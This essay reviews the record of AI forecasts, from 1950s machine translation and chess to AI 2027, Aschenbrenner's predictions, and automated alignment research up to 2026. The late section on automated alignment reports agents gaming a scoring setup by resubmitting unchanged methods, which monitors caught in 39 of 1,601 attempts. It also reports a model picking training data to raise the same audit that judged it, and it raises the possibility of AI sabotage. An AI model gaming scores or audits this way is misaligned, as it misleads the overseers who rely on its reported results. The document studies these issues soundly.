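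The weather system worked because forecasts use few words and repeat the same patterns, much like the chemistry sentences of 1954. General translation improved greatly only when researchers stopped writing rules and trained neural networks on huge collections of text. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something like this. He thought translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function that anyone could describe.

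Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that no "existing or imaginable" program could have enough of it to choose the right meaning of "pen". People write constantly about boxes, toys and playpens, and a network trained to predict their words learns some of what they know about sizes, without anyone having to write the universal encyclopedia.

Knowledge about sizes was still a hard test in the 2010s. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) proposed testing translation programs with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. The French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to work out which one "it" refers to before choosing the pronoun. By about 2020, the best language models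 solved roughly nine out of ten English puzzles of this kind.

That result probably overstates the models' understanding, because some of the puzzles, like Bar-Hillel's sentence, appear widely on the web and so in the models' training text. Ambiguity also remained a research problem. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) examined ways to make such models better at choosing the right meaning.

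Bar-Hillel (1962) went further than he had in 1960 and forecast that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator, even for scientific texts. This was too pessimistic for common languages and routine texts. He also reported the view that the field would probably stay stuck without a radical change of approach, which was correct. His warning about smooth but wrong sentences has held up too. Modern systems write so fluently that their mistakes are hard to spot, and people still check translations of contracts and drug instructions.

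### Chess

Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, 30 years later than Simon had predicted.

Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history, according to which some of the early researchers believed that great chess playing contained the core of human intellectual behavior. They hoped to find the principles of intelligence in chess and apply them to other work. According to the same history, somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

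Deep Blue won by using special chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from in a typical position, so looking ahead n moves, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about

35ⁿ positions

In three minutes Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions, enough to look almost seven moves ahead if it examined every line of play. But a program can skip a line once it has proved that the line can't change its choice of move, which requires no theory of how people think. At best, this reduces the number of positions it must examine to look n moves ahead from about 35^n to about 35^(n/2), so the same three minutes are enough to look nearly 14 moves ahead.

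Hubert Dreyfus underestimated search because he treated the human way of playing chess as if it were the only practical one. In a 1965 report, he argued that strong players see the board as a whole and are drawn to the part that matters, while a program that counts out moves cannot keep up with their exponential growth. He was right about the players and about the weak programs of the time. But he lost a game to an MIT program in 1967, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov without seeing the board as a person does.

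Dreyfus did better on most other subjects. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers who dismissed him, but after reading the 1965 report he found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Taken literally, those statements were also forecasts about neural networks, which run on digital computers.

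By 2006, less than ten years after Deep Blue's win, a program on an ordinary personal computer could beat the world champion. But the expectation that success in chess would carry over to everything else was wrong. Deep Blue could not play checkers or hold a conversation. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, which gives some support to the old hope of finding general principles in games. However, it had to train separately for each game, and the general-purpose systems of the 2020s came mostly from learning to predict text.

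### How much the early researchers promised

I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, shared Simon's optimism and gave unusually specific dates for a machine that could outdo people intellectually. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 his guess was about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

The most extreme forecast of the period, and the least reliable, appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970. The article said Marvin Minsky expected a machine to reach average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having made the prediction. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One of Shakey's researchers said his group never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computers during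 his visit.

If Minsky's denial of the *Life* quotation is accepted, his forecasting still looks wrong by decades, though not absurd. He later said that in those days he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981. In 1961, Minsky, who was then 33 and died in 2016, had said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

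Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, so the published forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was. The founders' failure made later researchers careful. One collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Some saved their owners money. By 1986, one that configured computer orders was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, while investment was still heavy, to warn each other about what would follow if expectations rose too high. That year a *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser discussed the hope that medical specialists would pool their knowledge in a program better than any doctor, but described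 such programs as "years and years away".

### Watson

IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and IBM soon began adapting it to medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, then stopped the project without using the adviser to treat patients. The hospital had switched to a new patient record system during the project, and the adviser did not work with it.

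Doctors at a New York cancer hospital trained another product, Watson for Oncology, on a small number of invented patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT published details from internal IBM documents that described some of the product's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business to an investment firm.

The quiz had tested Watson on questions with agreed answers, and it could stay silent when its confidence was low. If a system is right 90 percent of the time on the 70 percent of questions where its confidence is high, and half the time on the rest, it can be 90 percent accurate in a quiz by skipping the rest. A hospital can't skip its difficult patients, and the system's accuracy across all the questions would be only 78 percent. In cancer care, specialists may also disagree about the best treatment, so there isn't always an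 agreed answer to learn from.

### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

He was close to right about some images. By 2021 several programs had matched or beaten radiologists at finding particular diseases in stored scans. The best evidence from practice is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In results published in 2025, radiologists working with AI found 29 percent more cancers than those working without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. Two radiologists normally read each screening scan in Sweden, but in the AI group only one read the scans that the program rated as low-risk. A radiologist still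 read every scan, so the trial supports using AI as an assistant for one kind of image.

Hinton's advice about training has fared much worse. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 training places in radiology, according to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. She put radiologists' average income at about $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Prices rose about 36 percent over the same period, so the real increase was about 9 percent. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. In a 2024 survey of European radiologists, nearly half said they used AI, up from a fifth in 2018.

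These figures do not show that AI created the extra jobs. Populations are aging and doctors order more scans. They do show that a hospital can adopt AI and still need more radiologists, partly because reading images is only some of the work. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures and supervise trainees. If reading takes up a share s of their time and AI cuts reading time by a fraction c, the time needed for the same number of patients falls to

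1 − s × c

In a 2013 study in Vancouver, radiologists spent about 36 percent of their time reading images. If AI cut all reading time by 44 percent, radiologists would still need 84 percent of their present hours, and a 19 percent rise in the number of patients would use up the whole saving. The 44 percent figure is generous, because the Swedish saving came from dropping second readings in screening. Even if AI did all the reading, hospitals would need 64 percent of the present radiologist hours.

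In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may yet be right about the direction. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed his advice and stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in about 2022, during a shortage.

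## AI forecasts since 2021: tests passed early and work that remained

Unlike Hinton, who expected too much of AI in hospitals, professional forecasters underestimated its progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered prizes for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. One benchmark, MATH, contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved 6.9 percent of these problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, and just over 50 percent by June 2025.

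*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that Google published a score of 50.3 percent on the day the first forecasts came due. AI had roughly reached the level forecast for 2025, about three years early.

### Scores that came early

The forecasts for the other three benchmarks were closer:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
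| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The one benchmark where progress was slower than forecast was also the only one of the four designed to test reliability.

Better forecasters might not have helped much. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 by how optimistic the contestants were about MATH. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50 percent even by 2026, in a separate forecast for which Steinhardt paid about $2,500. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

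The forecasters had almost no trend to extend because researchers had tried only a few models on MATH. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested using other new benchmarks as a reference class. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Practice helped the forecasters only partly. In the contest's second year, the MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it, according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*.

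AI also reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, earlier than forecasters expected. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching it by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025, although none of them solved the sixth problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems earned perfect scores a year later.

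By then AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with formal proof checkers confirming the results. According to that article, several people said the agents still couldn't explain their research well enough to write a paper. That may soon change. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, but warned that those without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians now have to check them.

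Forecasters did better when they looked only one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
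| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These people were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A more typical group of experts would probably have forecast less progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

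Even optimistic forecasters can underestimate AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published new forecasts in January 2026. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Cotra 2026), she explains that within about two months, her predictions about software engineering felt "much too conservative".

Experts also expect a long wait between machines being able to do all the work and actually doing it. In a large survey summarized by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later. That gap is a shaky estimate, because the previous survey's dates were 2060 and 2164, and changes in wording alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

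### What SWE-bench measured

Programming is a good place to look for this lag because AI companies have tried hard to automate it and programmers adopted the tools quickly. SWE-bench gives an AI system a reported problem from an open-source project and checks its solution with automatic tests. When researchers introduced the benchmark in October 2023, the best model solved about 2 percent of the problems. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that people had checked. The best score on it was 72 percent by the end of 2024 and 80.9 percent a year later.

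That was very fast, but forecasters had expected more. Analysts at Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling. They doubted that faulty problems explained it, because other studies had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent, and 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

An audit OpenAI published in February 2026 suggests that faulty problems were at least part of the answer. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent. A model that solved all 500 correctly, but had its solutions to these 82 rejected, would score about 84 percent.

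Models could still pass some of the faulty tests by luck or by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

The rise from 2 percent was too large for these faults to explain, so models had clearly become much better at fixing software. But near the top of the scale, a few extra points might reflect better programming, more memorization, or solutions that happened to match flawed tests.

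### From passing tests to finished software

Even a sound test leaves out some of what maintainers care about, such as whether new code is readable, has documentation and fits the rest of the project.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had a model attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests in 38 percent of the tasks, but none of it was ready to be added to the projects' shared code. In a larger study in 2026, METR asked maintainers to review AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and they would have rejected roughly half.

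If that rate applied to a model that scored 80.9 percent, maintainers would accept only about 40 percent of its solutions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because a human programmer would usually get comments on a rejected solution and try again. Many of the rejected solutions may have needed only small fixes.

Because repairs take time, METR also measured whether AI made programmers faster. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterward they still believed that it had.

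This was a small trial with tools that are now old, and the developers already knew their projects well, so AI had less to add. METR's follow-up suggested that newer tools were saving time. But METR considered the estimate unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, to avoid having to work without AI. Those developers probably gained the most from the tools, so leaving them out would make the gain look too small.

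METR's original trial is still a good reason to be careful with surveys, because its developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The staff had newer tools than METR's developers, so they may be right.

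Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work further, from coding to release and download. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Coding, like a radiologist's reading of scans, is only part of the job. If it takes up a share s of the work on a release, and AI makes it k times as fast, output rises by a factor of

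1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With k = 2.8 (a 180 percent increase), output rises by 30 percent if coding is about 36 percent of the work. The calculation is only illustrative, because more activity is not the same as faster work. Programmers may also be writing more code for each release, or starting projects they have not released yet.

Although releases have grown slowly, people value the tools enough to pay for them, and the optimists in the 2025 survey badly underestimated how much they would pay. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the error. But threefold growth, the high end of what many expected, would have raised revenue from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion.

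### How AI 2027 estimated the remaining work

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is one of the most explicit attempts to estimate the work that remains after AI passes a benchmark. It describes AI automating coding in early 2027 and then rapidly becoming far more capable than people. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supporting forecast, estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". Such a system could do any coding job the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and the company could run 30 copies for each human research engineer on 5 percent of its computers.

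Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a solution by human experts. The two forecasters treated the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. At the time, the best system scored about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They then used their judgment to choose wider ranges for the date.

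They next listed what a system with that score would still lack, and defined each requirement so that it included all the earlier ones. For each gap, they estimated how many months it would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did the same. These are their median estimates:

| What the system must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
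|---|---|---|---|
| Finish projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialized work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Reach the required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
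| **Sum of the medians, in months** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Finally, a simulation drew a random value for each gap, added these values to a saturation date, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research. The median dates over many runs were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Adding up the medians underestimates the total time. Lifland's median for working without ready-made tests is six months, but his 80 percent range runs from 0.8 to 45 months, and the average for the kind of skewed distribution he used is about 21 months. The simulation includes these long delays, which the medians alone don't show.

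Lifland and FutureSearch gave the same range for the date of saturation, September 2025 to January 2031, so most of the four-year gap between their median dates comes from how long they expected the remaining work to take after saturation. FutureSearch's essay *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* roughly agrees with the forecast up to saturation but disputes how long the rest would take.

The list is much more detailed than Dostert's forecast of machine translation, but it can still omit something. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* says that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps after closing the first ones. The reply is that people did once make this mistake about chess, but that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal.

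Lifland's "anything else" is 13 percent of the total, and FutureSearch's is 20 percent. Nobody has a record of similar projects that could show whether either share is enough.

### titotal's criticisms and the authors' replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecast's code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) objected most strongly to how the forecast treated time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had found that time horizons were doubling every several months.

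Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40 to 45 percent chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time for all future doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When someone cut the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. The forecast therefore depends very heavily on the shape of its curve.

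titotal also found that the simulation didn't use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used the forecasters' own ranges instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the range from the fit. A graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the model either. And the available data could not settle which curve was right. titotal drew six curves, each with some argument behind it, which put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

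Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with him. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model at all, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They disagreed that a forecaster should leave out an important factor because there is little data on it, and they thought their model was the least bad one available.

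Later results support the forecasters on one point, their use of outside knowledge to set the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve, although their ceiling of 2 was still a guess. When titotal had a computer fit the ceiling to the scores, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. titotal didn't believe this and presented it as evidence that such a fit is worthless. Lifland answered that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when people had already written solutions that scored 1. By the end of 2025, the best AI score was 1.13.

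titotal's broader criticism holds up better. The simulation produced precise-looking distributions from numbers that its authors had mostly chosen by judgment. Lifland conceded that readers could have come away with the wrong impression. This doesn't make the judgments bad, but readers should give them the weight of a few informed opinions and not of a measured trend.

Lifland's revised model from May 2025 moved his median for this method from 2028 to 2030, with an 80 percent range from 2026 to 2095. In December the team released a new model that relies heavily on time horizons.

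### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that progress on the quantities it could measure was moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace:

| Prediction | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
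| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The mean of the individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the paper's preferred figure is an average by category, which is lower.

They graded the qualitative predictions more generously. They rated one passage, in which coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs, as fairly accurate, although they did not think people had used agents that way especially often.

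By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate to 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If the pace stays constant, the date moves as follows:

new date = April 2025 + (forecast date − April 2025) / pace

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in about March 2028, and at 70 to 90 percent, it would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. These dates are not the authors' own forecasts. Even in April 2025, after allowing for factors outside their models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

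The calculation also assumes that progress on the measured quantities shows how fast the other gaps are closing. A company could be on schedule for benchmark scores and revenue while making little progress on vague instructions or connected projects. The manager in the earlier example made a similar mistake by counting finished tasks and missing the flawed ones. One of the more relevant measures, how much AI speeds up research software, was behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

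Time horizons in 2025 grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. That is a success, but one year is too short to tell an accelerating curve from steady exponential growth. The test may also be hard to repeat. In the same run, the time horizon reaches about three working weeks at an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

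### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in June 2024 with a simpler method. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He expected these models to look more like "drop-in remote worker replacements" than chatbots.

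Aschenbrenner measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. Each was growing about tenfold every two years, so together they would multiply effective compute by 10,000 in four years. He expected a factor of about 100,000, which requires at least one of them to grow faster than the trend. He thought this would bring another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

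In his view, turning a chatbot into a worker would take both more computing power and what he called "unhobbling", which means giving models tools and fixing the obvious ways in which they fall short of their abilities. He described many of these fixes as low-hanging fruit. His argument is a milestone forecast because it treats the remaining obstacles as the easy part.

Aschenbrenner used the surprise over MATH as evidence that people should never bet against deep learning. It is good evidence against forecasters who expect benchmark scores to stall, but much weaker evidence about unhobbling, because MATH did not test whether a model could work as a colleague.

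*Situational Awareness A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) rated his forecast of growth in effective compute as on track and said investment had exceeded his expectations. It marked as wrong his forecast that open-source models would fade, and listed his forecast about AI researchers as unresolved. An earlier evaluation, *How did Leo do* (2026), was also fairly favorable. Both relied heavily on Claude, a model made by one of the companies whose progress they were judging, so they are useful summaries but not independent.

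The scorecard's assessment of AI revenue is already out of date. It rated revenue as well behind Aschenbrenner's figure of about $100 billion a year. By August, press reports put Anthropic above $65 billion and OpenAI above $40 billion, which together exceed $100 billion. A stricter reading of the forecast might require one company to reach that figure alone.

The forecast about researchers is harder to settle. In June the scorecard found no demonstration of AI carrying out research from start to finish on its own. In September OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, but under human direction. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than most people expected in 2024, but it does not replace a researcher.

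The deadline is also unclear, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The scorecard used the later date, which fits his projections through the end of 2027 and leaves more than a year before the deadline.

The "drop-in" part of Aschenbrenner's forecast should be scored separately. In a test, a model might do everything a remote engineer does, yet still need the employer to rewrite instructions, arrange access to systems and check the results. An employer doesn't have to reorganize its office for a competent new hire. It would help to compare how many hours of other people's work an AI worker and a person in the same job need in their first month.

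## The expectation that AI will solve the remaining problems itself

An AI system that could do a researcher's job could also work on the problems that still kept it out of ordinary use. Fusion ignition didn't offer this advantage, because a burning fuel capsule doesn't help anyone design a cheaper one. Forecasters who rely on this difference expect only a short lag between the AI milestone and ordinary use.

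### Good's machines

I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he had given at IBM. Once someone had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, that "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines", and that people would no longer need to work.

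Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. He thought no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was close to a critical size, so very little time would pass between having no good machine and having a great many excellent ones.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he made his guess of 1978, put the cost between $50 million and $5 billion. Medicine would then make "giant strides every month". If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he wrote, machines would still search for information, translate languages, and write music and poetry, but most of the results would seem uninspired. He thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling. The book's editor added a note that some scientific problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence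 for a long time.

According to Muehlhauser, Good thought in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed humans in every intellectual activity would probably arrive before the end of the century. In 1970 he guessed it would arrive in about 1994.

All these dates passed without anyone building the machine, so the forecasts were wrong about its timing, but we can't yet tell whether it would have solved the remaining problems. Good also underestimated the length of the transition, since AI systems became useful enough to earn tens of billions of dollars a year while people still directed the research. He would probably have welcomed the longer transition, because he wanted people to have time to adapt.

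### OpenAI's plan for alignment

Good also wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this problem alignment, and OpenAI planned to have machines do much of the work on it as well.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the team's two leaders, describes the second step as "using it to solve the rest of the problem".

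For the first step of OpenAI's plan, people would still have to train the automated researcher on tasks they found hard to judge, search it for harmful behavior, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. OpenAI defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. That makes the forecast much easier to score than most, and its deadline is July 2027.

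OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The company had promised it 20 percent of the computing power secured by July 2023, but Fortune (2024) reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received that share. As with Livermore's power plant, a missed deadline would be little evidence of whether the plan could have worked. OpenAI still had to decide how much computing power to devote to alignment, which no automated researcher could have decided for it.

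### Automated researchers and known faults

By 2026 other researchers had automated a narrower part of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

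For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The score was a geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve the model's results on all of them to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

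They then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. Running five agents for that long costs about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the chips that train the models. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

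This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. In a fairer test of whether the agents needed human guidance, 30 runs began from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

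In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet had chosen the data by trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65 percent probably overstates how well the model behaved.

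All ten faults already had tests, which is a serious limit. An agent can't measure its progress on a fault that nobody has noticed or written a test for. Some faults may also appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and an agent that has to wait days for each result can't try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment might then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities.

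OpenAI's team had aimed at a harder problem, aligning systems whose work people can't reliably judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research on this problem could go wrong even if no AI system sabotaged it. The research could contain errors that neither people nor AI agents noticed. Unlike a known failure to find a solution, these errors could leave everyone falsely confident that the next system was safe.

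Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The true number could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases.

### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI has set dates for automating AI research in general. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems that could do more advanced AI research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

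OpenAI's "intern", the system mentioned earlier, does well-defined tasks under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. People still supervise that work. Most of the other figures also come from AI companies or from people estimating their own productivity:

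| Measure | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Reached by September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Gain in productivity at Anthropic | About fourfold | Its staff |
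| Gain in productivity among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers, in a METR survey |
| Two papers on open research questions | Both rejected | Authors of the original papers |

The first three rows measure what agents do or how much people use them, not how much faster research has become. A share that rose 100-fold must have started below 1 percent.

The last row comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit to spend on experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

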